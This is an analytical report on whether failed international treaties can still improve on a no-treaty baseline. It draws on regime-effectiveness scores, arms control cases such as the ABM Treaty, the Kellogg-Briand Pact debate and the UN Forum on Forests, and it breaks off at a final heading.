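# Whether a treaty that fails can still leave the world better off than no treaty

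## What counts as a failed treaty, and what it is compared with

A treaty is a written agreement by which states bind themselves under international law. States use treaties to limit weapons, cut pollution, contain disease and protect human rights, but the results often disappoint. Governments sometimes conclude a treaty that misses its goals, or negotiate for years without concluding one. Diplomats and scholars disagree about which failure is worse. The disagreement matters in practice because a government with a weak draft must decide whether to sign it or reject it.

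The way to tell whether a treaty did any good is to compare its outcome with the no-treaty baseline, meaning the best estimate of what would have happened had states not made the treaty. The public usually compares the outcome with what the parties promised, which cannot settle the question. Parties that deliver only a quarter of what they promised may still improve on the baseline, and parties may also keep every promise without changing anything.

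In this report, a failed treaty is one that states concluded but that did not achieve its stated goals. Those goals can be broader than the duties it places on the parties. Suppose a pollution treaty requires each party to cut emissions by 30 per cent, with the stated aim of saving forests. If the parties make the cut and the forests die anyway, the treaty has failed.

### How a treaty begins and ends

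Negotiators first agree on a text and adopt it by voting, initialling or signing. South Africa's foreign ministry, DIRCO, defines adoption as the step that establishes the treaty's form and content. States then sign the treaty. If it requires ratification, a state that has only signed has not yet accepted its obligations, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms*. The state has authenticated the text and taken on one duty, which is to refrain in good faith from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose.

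Ratification is the formal act of consent, and in many countries the government needs parliament's approval first. A state that did not sign can often accede later. Accession has the same legal effect as ratification, as the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) explains.

A treaty binds its parties only once it enters into force, typically after a set number of states have ratified it, which can take years. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which contains most of these rules, opened for signature in May 1969 and entered into force in January 1980. Many treaties include an exit clause. If a treaty has none, Article 56 of the convention permits withdrawal only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies such a right, and the state must give at least twelve months' notice.

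### Kinds of failure

Treaties fail at each of these stages, and some fail even after every stage has gone smoothly. Seven kinds of failure recur, and one treaty can fail in several of these ways.

- Some treaties are empty by design. The political scientist Radoslav Dimitrov uses the term "empty institution" for an agreement or body whose rules leave it no power to make or carry out policy, and the United Nations Forum on Forests is one of his examples.
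- Some are too shallow to matter much. The Sofia Protocol of 1988 required European states only to hold their emissions of nitrogen oxides at the 1987 level.
- Some never enter into force. Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed the SALT II treaty on nuclear arms in 1979, and the United States never ratified it.
- Some parties break a treaty in secret, as the Soviet Union did when it ran a germ-weapons programme under the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972.
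- Other parties obey, and the problem grows anyway. States with targets in the first period of the Kyoto Protocol on climate change met them, some by buying credits, while world emissions kept rising.
- Some treaties collapse. The arrangement for North Pacific fur seals is an example that the political scientist Oran Young gives in *Effectiveness of international environmental regimes* (2011) of one that succeeded for a time and then declined.
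- Some do harm through their side effects. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 capped battleships, and the naval powers competed in building cruisers instead.

Compliance records would show few of these failures, because a secret violator appears to comply until someone finds evidence, and an empty or shallow treaty requires little of its parties.

### Compliance, depth and effectiveness

Compliance is whether parties do what the treaty text requires. *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) defines depth as how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Effectiveness is how far the treaty moves the world from the no-treaty baseline towards the best joint outcome, which the parties would achieve if they cooperated fully.

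Downs and colleagues were answering a group of scholars, among them the international lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes, who had found that states generally keep their treaties even when there are few penalties for breaking them. The group attributed most breaches to vague texts, limited administrative capacity and social or economic changes outside a government's control, and recommended assistance over punishment. Downs and colleagues accepted that states generally comply but disputed what the group inferred from this, because states choose which treaties to make and seldom spend years negotiating rules they expect to break. Judging treaties by compliance is like judging school orchestras by counting wrong notes, since an orchestra that has lost most of its rehearsals can keep the count low by choosing easier music.

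In a simple model of a tariff treaty, Downs and colleagues suppose that two countries would each charge tariffs of 100 per cent if they did not cooperate. As the agreed cut gets larger, the gain from cheating rises faster than the gain from the treaty, so a larger cut needs a longer punishment to sustain it. On their assumptions, two periods of retaliation are enough to sustain a cut of 5 per cent, but even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent. A good compliance record without penalties may therefore mean only that governments agreed to small changes.

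In *Intergovernmental Institutions*, a review of research on environmental agreements, Mitchell, Underdal and colleagues concede that high compliance does not prove an agreement effective, but they point to many documented cases in which agreements led states to do less environmental harm than they otherwise would have. High compliance is therefore consistent both with agreements that changed what states did and with agreements that did not.

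An agreement on the Syr Darya, a river in Central Asia, shows how much the measures can differ. The river rises in Kyrgyzstan, which controls its main reservoir and wants to release water in winter to generate electricity. Farms downstream in Uzbekistan and Kazakhstan need the water in summer. Under the 1998 agreement, Kyrgyzstan releases water in the growing season, and its neighbours supply it with energy in winter. Bernauer and Siegfried (2008), in *Compliance and Performance in International Water Agreements*, compared actual releases with the agreed schedule, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and higher figures mean releases were better than required. The average for 1998 to 2006 was 0.9, which they considered high compliance. But the same calculation gives 1.1 for 1991 to 1997, so releases had, on average, already met the schedule before the agreement existed.

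### A score for effectiveness

To put a number on effectiveness, Helm and Sprinz (2000), in *Measuring the Effectiveness of International Environmental Regimes*, divide the improvement that a regime achieved by the improvement that was available. A regime, in this literature, is a treaty together with the rules, bodies and later agreements that surround it. Their formula is

E = (AP − NR) / (CO − NR)

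where AP is actual performance, NR is performance with no regime (the no-treaty baseline) and CO is the collective optimum (the best joint outcome). They measure all three in the same unit, such as the percentage by which emissions fall.

Suppose a pollutant's emissions would be 100 without a treaty and 40 at best, so the available improvement is 60. The parties promise to cut emissions to 60 but only reach 90. They have delivered 10 of the promised cut of 40, a shortfall of 75 per cent. The score is the actual improvement divided by the available improvement, which is 10/60, or about 0.17. The treaty failed by its own standard but still left less pollution than there would have been without it. If emissions had instead ended at 105, the improvement would be −5 and the score −5/60, or about −0.08, meaning the world would have been cleaner with no treaty.

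The three measures are only loosely related, as other promises and results show when the baseline stays at 100 and the best outcome at 40.

| Promised emissions | Actual emissions | Depth (100 minus the promise) | Did the parties comply? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 95 | 5 | Yes | 0.08 |
| 95 | 70 | 5 | Yes | 0.50 |
| 60 | 90 | 40 | No | 0.17 |
| 60 | 105 | 40 | No | −0.08 |
| 45 | 55 | 55 | No | 0.75 |

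The treaty with the highest score in the table is one that its parties broke, because they promised a great deal and fell somewhat short. The parties to the treaty with promised emissions of 95 and actual emissions of 70 did far more than the text required. This can happen in real regimes. Young attributes a sizable share of the success of environmental regimes to activities other than regulation, and regimes also produce shared knowledge about the problem.

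European air pollution comes close to that pattern. The Helsinki Protocol of 1985 required its parties to cut sulphur emissions by 30 per cent between 1980 and 1993. Helm and Sprinz estimate that emissions across 25 European countries, not all of them parties, would have fallen by 41 per cent without the regime. They fell by 49 per cent, and the best joint outcome was a fall of 62 per cent, which gives a score of 0.39. For nitrogen oxides, the Sofia Protocol required no reduction below the 1987 level. Emissions would have fallen by an estimated 11 per cent without the regime and fell by 14 per cent, while the best joint outcome was a fall of 21 per cent, which gives a score of 0.31. By these estimates, both protocols required less than Europe as a whole would have done anyway, but the regime around them still reduced emissions modestly.

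Countries' scores vary widely around the average. Bulgaria cut its sulphur emissions by 31 per cent, enough to satisfy the 30 per cent rule, but it would have cut them by an estimated 30 per cent without the regime, so its score is 0.01.

Sprinz and Helm (1999), in *The Effect of Global Environmental Regimes*, confine the score to the range from 0 to 1, so a negative value extends their method. The extension is natural because the formula can produce negative values, and excluding them would rule out harmful treaties by definition. Bernauer and Siegfried allow negative values in their version, which compares how far river flows were from the ideal under the 1998 agreement and in the years before it. Performance averaged −0.24 when they took Soviet-era management as the ideal and −0.71 when they used a computer model's optimum. (Their table prints these averages under the heading for variance,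 which cannot be negative.) By both standards, the flows were further from the ideal than in the years with no agreement, despite the good compliance record.

### How researchers estimate the baseline

Once states have made a treaty, researchers can only estimate the no-treaty baseline, and a bad estimate can reverse the conclusion about whether the treaty helped. For example, sulphur emissions in Eastern Europe dropped sharply in the decade after the Helsinki Protocol, but Helm and Sprinz (1999) pointed out in an earlier version of their study that the collapse of the region's economies might account for virtually all of that drop.

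They dealt with this by asking experts. For sulphur, teams in ten countries interviewed at least one senior expert each from government, environmental groups and universities. The researchers put the same questions to a long-standing specialist on the regime and averaged the answers where they differed. For nitrogen oxides they had only the specialist's estimates, and they advise more caution about that result.

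Helm and Sprinz then derived the best joint outcome from the baseline. A country acting alone cuts its emissions until the cost of cutting one more tonne equals the damage that tonne would do at home, whereas in the best joint outcome it also counts the damage to other countries. That outcome depends on how quickly damage grows with pollution. Helm and Sprinz assume that damage grows with the square of the excess over what the environment can absorb. If it grows only in proportion to the excess, the best joint cut in sulphur rises from 62 to 76 per cent, and the score falls from 0.39 to 0.24.

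Hovi, Sprinz and Underdal (2003), in *The Oslo-Potsdam Solution to Measuring Regime Effectiveness*, list other ways to build a baseline: simulations of how governments would have decided, calculations of each country's own costs and benefits, the situation before the treaty, and statistical models that separate the treaty's influence from other causes. Downs and colleagues suggest using the situation at the time of signing or a projection of the earlier trend, and call both crude. A baseline taken from before the treaty leaves out everything that would have changed since then without it. Mitchell and colleagues describe a different problem with statistical work. A state's existing interests shape both the obligations it accepts and how it later behaves, so its good behaviour after signing may not be a result of signing.

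Young, the method's most persistent critic, objected that a baseline of purely self-interested states ignores cooperation that might arise without a regime, and so makes the regime look more effective than it is. He also found it "disturbing" that a regime could earn a high score while its side effects left society worse off overall. Hovi and colleagues reply that the experts knew how much cooperation already existed and could allow for it. They agree that exact estimates of the baseline are often unreliable, but argue that comparisons between regimes can still be valid if the errors are similar in each case. Young (2003), in *Determining Regime Effectiveness*, maintained that the problems with both the baseline and the optimum remained.

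The argument about similar errors has some force for ranking treaties, but it gives little help in deciding whether a failed treaty was better than none. That depends on whether the outcome was better or worse than the baseline, so an error in the baseline can change the answer. In the sulphur case, with the best outcome held at 62, raising the experts' baseline from 41 to 45 would lower the score to about 0.24. Raising it by eight percentage points, to 49, would bring the score to zero, and anything higher would turn the published result from a modest success into a harm.

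### Three meanings of "no treaty"

Forecasting what would happen without a treaty requires specifying what "without a treaty" means. It could mean that states never make a treaty on the subject, that they have not made one yet but are still talking, or that they use other measures instead, such as national laws, trade restrictions or an informal understanding among a few large states.

If the alternative to the treaty that left emissions at 90 was no treaty ever and nothing in its place, emissions would have been 100 and the treaty scores 0.17. But if governments would otherwise have passed national laws that brought emissions down to 80, the baseline is 80 and the available improvement is 40. The same treaty, with the same results, then scores −10/40, or −0.25.

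If the alternative is more talks, the comparison depends on how long they take and how likely they are to succeed. If talks last four years with emissions at 100, and then produce a treaty that holds emissions at 70 for the next six, emissions average 82 over the decade, compared with 90 under the weak treaty. If the chance of success is p, and failure leaves emissions at 100 throughout, the expected average is 100 − 18p. Waiting is then better only if p is greater than 10/18, or about 56 per cent. This assumes that signing the weak treaty would have ended the search for a stronger one. The case for waiting is weaker if states could sign now and still improve the treaty later.

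The Syr Darya study shows the same ambiguity in a real case. Bernauer and Siegfried took 1991 to 1997 as their baseline because no agreement on the reservoir was in place. But negotiations began soon after the Soviet Union broke up, and in February 1992 the new states agreed to keep the Soviet principles for sharing water until they had a new system. The negative scores therefore come from comparing the 1998 agreement with a period of continuing talks and a stopgap understanding. Bernauer and Siegfried considered another baseline, in which Kyrgyzstan would have run the reservoir only to produce as much electricity as it could use or export, but regional experts thought that very unlikely. The agreement would have looked less harmful, and perhaps useful, compared with that much worse alternative.

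When talks end with no treaty, anyone judging the outcome can observe the world without a treaty but has to estimate what treaty negotiators might have concluded. The fairer comparison is with the weak draft under discussion when the talks broke up, unless the states that mattered would have joined and kept a stronger treaty. Critics of a failed conference tend to imagine a strong treaty instead.

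## The view that a failed treaty is still better than none

A government can defend signing a weak draft by comparing it with having no treaty. Supporters of this view argue that few treaties leave their parties behaving exactly as before, and that a small improvement is better than none. The view is most defensible as a presumption that evidence of harm can overturn.

The most general support for this view comes from Chayes and Chayes (1993). In *On Compliance*, they assume that states generally keep their treaties, though they admit that nobody can prove it. Counting cases of compliance would not settle the question, since nobody knows how to weigh Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They base the assumption on how governments work. Officials lack the time to recalculate whether each commitment is still worth keeping,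 so they follow the existing rule until something forces a review. Ministries also run on routine, and an official who wants to break a treaty openly has to win over colleagues who would find it easier to keep it.

### Partial restraint and time gained

Routine legal checks can restrain even a government that would rather be free of a treaty. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 barred the United States and the Soviet Union from building nationwide defences against each other's missiles. In the 1980s the Reagan administration wanted a defence based in space, but Congress insisted that its tests comply with the stricter of two readings of the treaty. The Defense Department set up a legal unit to check each proposed test, and the unit concluded that the hardware was too weak, or otherwise unable, to work as part of a real system. Chayes and Chayes note that the unit's rules were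 secret and that the United States would probably not have accepted the same reasoning from the Soviet Union. The United States was judging its own compliance, but without the treaty it could have tested whatever it was able to build.

Chayes and Chayes do not expect perfect compliance. They ask whether breaches stay at a level the parties can accept, much as American police tolerate drivers who go perhaps ten miles an hour over the limit. The ABM Treaty allowed early-warning radars only on the edge of the national territory, facing outwards, but the Soviet Union built a large one near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, about 700 kilometres from the nearest border. The United States protested for years and tied the issue to progress on new arms agreements, but never seriously considered withdrawing. Moscow eventually admitted the breach and agreed to remove the radar, and the central bargain against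 nationwide missile defences held throughout.

However, the Soviet Union had earlier built radars as far as 400 kilometres from the border, and some observers thought that American silence about those had encouraged it to choose Krasnoyarsk.

Restraint that ends early can still delay harm. For example, emissions of a pollutant that accumulates might be 100 units a year without a treaty. A treaty that holds them at 90 for five years and then collapses keeps 50 units out of the environment, provided that emissions then rise no higher than 100. In arms control, the gain comes from what changes during the delay. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. Argentina, Brazil and South Africa also refused at first, but by the early 1990s each had either joined or announced that it would observe the treaty's norms. A rule that only slows the spread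 of weapons may last until governments more willing to accept it take office.

### Inspectors, records and a public standard

Many treaties set up bodies that gather information, and states can keep using them after the treaty has disappointed them. Some are much stronger than others. The political scientist Xinyuan Dai contrasts the NPT, whose organisation carries out routine and special inspections, with most human rights treaties, where monitoring depends largely on what governments and campaigners report. Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme while it belonged to the NPT. But when the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to accept inspection after the Gulf War of 1991, the International Atomic Energy Agency already had inspectors to send. They found that the programme had drawn on suppliers in the United States and West Germany.

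Negotiators can also learn from a failed treaty what to ask for in the next one. From 1954, governments limited how much oil tankers could discharge at sea with their ballast water. They tightened the limits repeatedly, but the results were modest because nobody could easily check what a captain did in mid-ocean. In 1978 they instead required new tankers to have separate ballast tanks, which keep the oil and water apart. Shipping authorities could easily check for the tanks, compliance came close to 100 per cent, and the new ships discharged almost no oil. Besides the earlier failure, Chayes and Chayes credit the growing strength of environmental groups, which had drawn the big oil companies away from their old alliance with the shipping industry.

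A treaty also gives other states grounds for complaint. Because of the ABM Treaty, American diplomats could demand an explanation for the Krasnoyarsk radar, which would otherwise have been an ordinary military worry. The Soviet government had to give one, and at first it claimed that the radar tracked objects in space. Chayes and Chayes call this process "jawboning". As each excuse fails, the government has fewer ways to avoid choosing between complying with a rule it accepted and openly defying it.

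Such pressure can work even when a treaty lets parties opt out. In 1989 the parties to the treaty on trade in endangered species banned commercial trade in ivory. Japan, a major trader, could have exempted itself by entering a reservation. It decided not to after the United States hinted at trade sanctions and it became clear that other parties might refuse Japan's offer to host their next meeting.

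### Leverage for groups at home

Human rights treaties seldom bring even this much pressure from other states. A government that breaks trade rules risks losing access to its partner's market, but no government can usefully respond to torture abroad with torture at home, and few will pay for sanctions on behalf of another country's citizens. In *Mobilizing for Human Rights*, the political scientist Beth Simmons (2009) accepts this and looks for the treaty's influence inside the country that ratified it.

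She describes three ways a treaty can have an effect. Ratification can bring an issue onto the national agenda when leaders would otherwise have left it alone. Lawyers can cite the treaty in court, and in some countries judges can enforce it. The treaty can also encourage people to organise. Whether they do depends on how much they value the right and how likely they think they are to win it. A treaty improves their odds because they can hold the government to its public promise.

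Simmons expects the largest effects in countries that are neither stable democracies nor stable autocracies, because people in a stable autocracy have little chance of winning their demands, while people in a stable democracy already enjoy most of the rights in question. Her statistics are consistent with this, though other scholars dispute them. *Mobilizing Civil Rights* (2023), a later restatement of the theory, holds that people need both the motive and the means to voice their demands, and that a treaty has little effect where they lack either.

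The theory also covers governments that ratify without intending to comply. A ruler who controls the press and thinks only of the next few years may ratify for the praise. Augusto Pinochet's military government in Chile ratified the UN Convention against Torture, and later governments used the convention to hold him to account.

Simmons thinks a norm is less effective without a treaty. Customary international law forbids torture even by states that have signed nothing, but she argues that an explicit and voluntary promise raises firmer expectations. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975 complicates her argument. It was not legally binding, but it contained human rights provisions that applied to Eastern Europe, and Chayes and Chayes count it among the human rights agreements whose authority helped to set off the revolutions of the 1980s. Simmons grants that such documents can raise expectations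 too, but replies that only a legal commitment gives courts something to enforce. If the realistic alternative to a failed treaty is a political declaration, some of the treaty's apparent benefit would have occurred without it.

### How a norm can outlast the text

A norm is a shared expectation about how states should behave, and it can survive the treaty that stated it, as the norm against gas warfare did. Researchers describe a common sequence in how norms spread. Campaigners first persuade a few governments. Once enough governments accept the norm, others follow quickly because they want to conform and look legitimate. Eventually people stop arguing about it.

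Women's suffrage followed this pattern. Campaigners took from 1848 to 1930 to win the vote in twenty states, and then some 48 more adopted it within twenty years, including countries with no strong movement at home. A treaty can speed up this process by defining the norm and what counts as breaking it, which helps governments coordinate their disapproval.

### The Kellogg-Briand Pact

The most ambitious claim of this kind concerns the Kellogg-Briand Pact, which scholars usually treat as a cautionary tale, according to War on the Rocks' *The False Dawn of International Law*. More than a dozen countries signed the pact in Paris in August 1928, renouncing war as an instrument of national policy. By 1934, 63 nations had ratified it, more than had ratified any earlier treaty (Cochran 2018, *The Hidden Success of the 1928 Peace Pact*). By the early 1940s, every original signatory except Ireland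 was at war.

The pact had no enforcement provisions, and one American senator mocked it as an "international kiss". Its promoters disagreed about its purpose. The historian James Shotwell hoped it would lead the United States into a system of sanctions, while the lawyer Salmon Levinson believed law could change people's habits without force.

Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro, law professors at Yale, argue in *The Internationalists* (2017) that the pact nevertheless changed the world by making conquest illegal. Under the older law, a state could acquire territory by winning a war, and neutral countries could not impose economic sanctions on the aggressor. The pact removed the legal basis for both rules. After Japan invaded Manchuria in 1931, the American Secretary of State, Henry Stimson, told Japan and China that the United States would not recognise gains made in breach of the pact. The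 League of Nations soon took the same position. Non-recognition made conquest less profitable, since a conqueror could not easily sell the resources of the land it had seized or get mail delivered there.

To measure the change, Hathaway and Shapiro compiled a record of more than 800 transfers of territory between 1816 and 2014. They summarised the results in *Roundtable XXI-15* (Jackson, Gorman and colleagues, 2019), an exchange with their critics.

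| Period | Conquests per year | Territory conquered per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1816 to 1928 | 1.21 | 295,486 sq km |
| 1929 to 1948 | Slightly fewer | Slightly less |
| After 1948 | 0.26 | 14,950 sq km |

Before 1928, states conquered territory equal to about eleven Crimeas a year, Hathaway and Shapiro write in Gulf News' *Outlawing war, it actually worked*. The average state could then expect to lose territory to a conqueror about once in a human lifetime, and after 1948 the rate fell to once or twice in a thousand years. The Kellogg-Briand Pact's first two decades brought little improvement, but Hathaway and Shapiro stress that the victors of the Second World War undid nearly all the conquests of those years. The main exception was the Soviet Union's gains. Their data stop before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, so the figures cannot show whether the low rate has lasted.

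Some critics question the count of conquests. The political scientist Dan Altman, as reported by the blog Duck of Minerva, pointed out that the data omit failed attempts to take territory, so a fall in successful conquests could mean that states try less often or that they fail more often. Another critic, writing for History News Network, asked how the researchers had counted colonial expansion, and noted that European empires kept using force against subject peoples after 1928.

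The historian Stephen Wertheim, a contributor to the roundtable by Jackson and colleagues, objects that the pact outlawed all war and that Hathaway and Shapiro unfairly changed the standard for success by counting only conquest. He is right about the text, but his objection shows only that the pact failed, which everyone accepts. It doesn't show whether the world would have been worse without the pact.

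The timing is a bigger problem. Conquest dropped only twenty years after the pact, and much else happened in between. The political scientist John Mueller argues that the First World War had already turned opinion against war and that the League of Nations had set up a system against changing borders by force. He thinks much the same would have happened without the pact. The historian Daniel Gorman gives more weight to the Second World War and the settlement that followed. He adds that states became better at governing their own land and so had less reason to take their neighbours'. Wertheim emphasises the UN Charter of 1945, which also prohibited the use of force but gave the Security Council power to authorise it. He argues that the Charter's American planners drew less on the pact than on models they associated with armed force, such as the League and the British Empire.

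American military power may have deterred conquest directly, although Mueller doubts that it was necessary. Nuclear weapons could also help explain why the great powers have not fought one another since 1945, but they explain less well why so many weak states without nuclear protection have kept their territory.

Wertheim also suggests that the pact may have done harm. States with large empires appeared to be fixing borders in their own favour, which could have pushed Germany, Japan and Italy to seize land before it was too late. He presents this account as fitting the period about as well as the hopeful one, and he does not trace any particular decision to invade to the pact.

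Hathaway and Shapiro reply that they never claimed the pact worked alone, only that it began a change that took another world war and the founding of the United Nations to complete. They argue against Gorman that if conquest had merely stopped being worthwhile, governments would have found Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014 puzzling. Instead, the United States and the European Union called it illegal and imposed sanctions. They argue against Mueller that an event can be a cause even if the result would have happened anyway. If two independent fires burn down a house, each is a cause of the destruction, although either would have been enough.

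That defence weakens the case that the pact left the world better off, because an outcome with two sufficient causes would still have happened without one of them. Hathaway and Shapiro also think it highly likely that states would have restricted war by law later if they had not done so in 1928. Their remaining claim is that the pact brought the change forward, and Stimson's note is the best evidence for it. Stimson broke with long practice by refusing to recognise a conquest, and he gave the pact as his reason. Yet Japan held Manchuria until 1945. The pact probably hastened the change in law, but the evidence that it caused the fall in conquest after 1948 is much weaker.

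### Whether the benefits would have come anyway

The doubt that Downs and colleagues raised about good compliance records also applies to the other benefits. Some realists, who explain what states do by power and interest, go further and argue, in Simmons's summary, that treaties separate willing states from unwilling ones without changing either. She answers that governments would hardly resist human rights treaties so strongly if the treaties had no effect. But a government may refuse to ratify because it fears consequences that never arrive, or simply to please its supporters, which weakens her reply.

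Better evidence comes from cases where a treaty gave someone the means or the reason to act against their own inclination or a ruler's interest. Examples include the Pentagon's review of missile tests and the use of the torture convention against Pinochet. These cases show that a treaty can matter, but not how often it does.

A related objection is that norms follow behaviour. Mueller argues that the Kellogg-Briand Pact wrote down a norm that already existed. Women's suffrage fits the objection too, since dozens of states had adopted it before the United Nations opened a convention on women's political rights in 1953. But a treaty that only records what states already do can begin to matter later, when their interests change. Simmons describes international law as an anchor from which governments find it hard to drift. The superpowers were willing to give up nationwide missile defences when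 they signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 1972. Its restraining effect is easier to see a decade later, when an American president wanted such a defence and his lawyers had to vet the tests.

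## The view that a failed treaty is worse than none

Opponents argue that a failed treaty can leave the world worse off than no treaty if people's reactions to it do more damage than the treaty prevents. Voters may stop worrying, campaigners may lose their cause, and honest governments may disarm while dishonest ones hide their work. Supporters of failed treaties assume that a weak restraint adds to whatever governments would have done anyway.

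People with very different politics hold this view. *Enduring Arms Control Myths* (Dodge 2026), a study for an American think tank that favours stronger nuclear forces, concludes that the United States would probably be safer without the kind of arms control treaties it has usually made. During the forest talks of the 1990s, about 80 environmental groups, including Greenpeace and the World Wide Fund for Nature, opposed a global forest treaty because they expected it to harm forests.

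### False reassurance

A treaty can persuade people that someone has dealt with a danger when nobody has. Richard Perle, a Defense Department official under Ronald Reagan, argued in 1983 that democracies make sacrifices for defence only when they feel threatened, and that every appearance of cooperation with the Soviet Union weakened that feeling. Lewis (2009), in *The Lulling Effect of Arms Control*, adds that a later official used the same argument against a plan to verify the Biological Weapons Convention.

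Critics had already made this argument against the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground. General Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, feared a "euphoria in the West" that would make the allies less vigilant. The chiefs recommended safeguards and the Senate insisted on them. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Lulling and Stifling* (2014), the result was more than 700 underground tests, which suggests that the United States did not let down its guard. Another critic, the strategist Robert Strausz-Hupé, warned that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty would destroy NATO, but the alliance outlasted the Soviet Union.

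These episodes do not quite refute Perle, because the Senate demanded the safeguards in response to the warnings. Without the warnings, the treaty might have had more of a calming effect. Henry Kissinger made a different reply when he defended the SALT I agreements of 1972. He said that a government should not have to keep up tension with a rival to win support for weapons the country needs anyway. That is reasonable as advice, but Perle was describing how democracies actually behave.

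Climate policy offers better evidence about reassurance. In *International Commitments and Domestic Opinion*, Tingley and Tomz (2020) ran survey experiments in the United States on the Paris Agreement of 2015, which lets each country set its own target for emissions. They found much higher support for costly domestic policies in scenarios where the United States had joined, the opposite of what we would expect if treaties made people complacent. But a pledge that was too weak undercut support for stronger policies, because it made modest ones look legitimate. The experiments suggest that reassurance is a danger of weak pledges more than of treaties in general, though they measured opinions about imagined situations and so cannot show what governments would have done.

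### One-sided restraint

Dodge mainly objects that democracies keep arms control treaties but their rivals often do not. In Dodge's account, American officials follow a treaty's text closely and even avoid programmes that would violate its "spirit", while authoritarian governments ignore any limit that becomes inconvenient. Supporters of treaties can count the Pentagon's legal review of missile defence tests as a success, but on this view it looks like a handicap that the United States imposed on itself.

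Domestic politics can prolong the imbalance. A government that has presented a treaty as an achievement does not want to tell voters that the other side is cheating, so it plays down the evidence. Dodge adds that people who warn about the cheating risk being treated as enemies of peace.

The total number of weapons can be a poor guide to whether such a treaty helped. Suppose two rivals would each build 100 missiles without a treaty. The treaty limits each to 60, but one side obeys and the other secretly builds 100. The total falls from 200 to 160, so by that measure the treaty helped. But the side that obeyed is now outnumbered five to three instead of equal. The world is worse off if that imbalance makes war or blackmail likely enough to outweigh the benefit of having fewer missiles.

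Dodge's leading historical example is the Soviet buildup after 1972. Many American officials expected that if neither side built nationwide missile defences, the Soviet Union would stop expanding its offensive forces. Instead, it greatly increased the number and power of its strategic warheads in the 1970s and 1980s. However, SALT I limited missile launchers but not warheads, and the United States was also fitting more warheads to each missile. Much of the Soviet growth was therefore legal, and neither side was showing restraint on warheads.

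The example is also hard to reconcile with another of Dodge's arguments, that America's rivals arm to pursue their own goals, with little regard for what the United States does. If so, the Soviet Union would have built many of those warheads even without the treaties. The harm would then come only from the American weapons and defences that the treaties prevented.

Dodge's argument about the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has a similar problem. The US Senate rejected the treaty, but the United States has kept to its terms, and Dodge argues that the country lost much of its skill in making warheads while Russia and China improved theirs. But the United States stopped testing in 1992, four years before the treaty opened for signature. The treaty may have made it harder to resume testing, but it cannot have caused the decision to stop.

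### Secrecy and unregulated substitutes

When a treaty forbids one activity, people who still want its benefits may switch to something the treaty does not cover, as the naval powers did when they turned from battleships to cruisers in the 1920s. Whether the switch leaves the world worse off depends on how much of the old activity moves and how harmful the substitute is. If 60 per cent of a banned activity moves to a substitute that is twice as harmful, total harm rises to 120 per cent of its earlier level, but it falls to 30 per cent if the substitute is half as harmful.

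By this standard, the move to underground nuclear testing was probably an improvement for public health. Even if every atmospheric test had moved underground, people would have breathed in far less fallout. The treaty did much less to slow weapons development, and the safeguards may have led the United States to carry out more tests than it otherwise would have. Someone who cares mainly about fallout could therefore reach the opposite verdict from someone who cares mainly about the arms race.

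A failed treaty can also do harm by encouraging secrecy. When an activity is legal, other governments can often see roughly how large it is and prepare for it. A ban gives violators a reason to hide it, so their rivals may prepare for too small a threat, as when the Soviet Union secretly ran a germ-weapons programme in violation of a treaty that had no inspections. This counts against the treaty only to the extent that the programme would have been more visible, or smaller, without it, and armed forces keep many legal weapons secret too.

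### The United Nations Forum on Forests

A weak agreement can also take the place of a stronger one. The environmental groups that opposed a forest treaty expected this. Their *International Citizen Declaration Against a Global Forest Convention*, which the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) published as an annex, argued that governments would agree only on the weakest standards. Logging companies could then cite those standards as international approval, and stronger schemes, such as independent certification of timber, would suffer. Meanwhile, years of negotiation would give governments a reason to delay other action.

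Dimitrov, who has taken part in UN environmental negotiations since 1999, gives the most detailed account of how governments use a weak body in this way. He argues in *Empty Institutions in Global Environmental Politics* (2019) that governments create such bodies to hide the failure of talks and to head off demands for real policy. His cases are the United Nations Forum on Forests, the Commission on Sustainable Development and the 2009 Copenhagen Accord on climate change.

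The forest case began with ten years of argument over a binding treaty, which Canada and the European Union wanted. The United States and Brazil led the opposition, and most developing countries joined them. In an interview for The Ecopolitics Podcast's *Multilateral Agreements and Institutions in Global Ecopolitics* (2021), Dimitrov recalls being in the room near the end of the talks when the United States proposed a permanent forest organisation that would host non-binding discussions. The American delegate praised the value of forests at length.

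Other delegations disliked the idea at first because they saw little point in discussions that were unlikely to produce anything. They eventually accepted it, and the UN established the Forum in 2000. Governments negotiated its mandate word by word, and Dimitrov says the result was a Forum that could not make forest policy, carry it out, or fund anyone else's. When governments later blocked proposals for forest policy, they argued that the world already had a body for the subject.

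Supporters of a treaty agreed to this, according to *Hostage to Norms* (Dimitrov 2005), because of a norm that governments should deal with environmental problems together. The norm makes it embarrassing to walk away from failed talks, so even disappointed governments prefer to leave with something. Dimitrov calls some of the results "decoy" institutions because their function is to prevent governance.

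The Commission on Sustainable Development was a similar body with a wider subject. The UN set it up after the 1992 Rio Earth Summit to follow progress on the summit's plan of action, and much of the negotiation on forests took place under it. The Commission could review governments' actions and make recommendations, but it could not compel governments to act. In 2013 governments replaced it with another forum for discussion. An empty institution can thus last two decades, although it is hard to name a stronger body that this one prevented.

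Dimitrov does not call every weak agreement an empty institution. He helped negotiate the Paris Agreement as a member of the European Union's delegation, and he told The Ecopolitics Podcast that it is not clearly one. Many governments wanted strong policy, and the text requires each party to submit a more ambitious plan every five years. He accepts that countries such as Saudi Arabia and Russia could still use the agreement as an excuse for doing little.

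### Whether the Forum blocked anything

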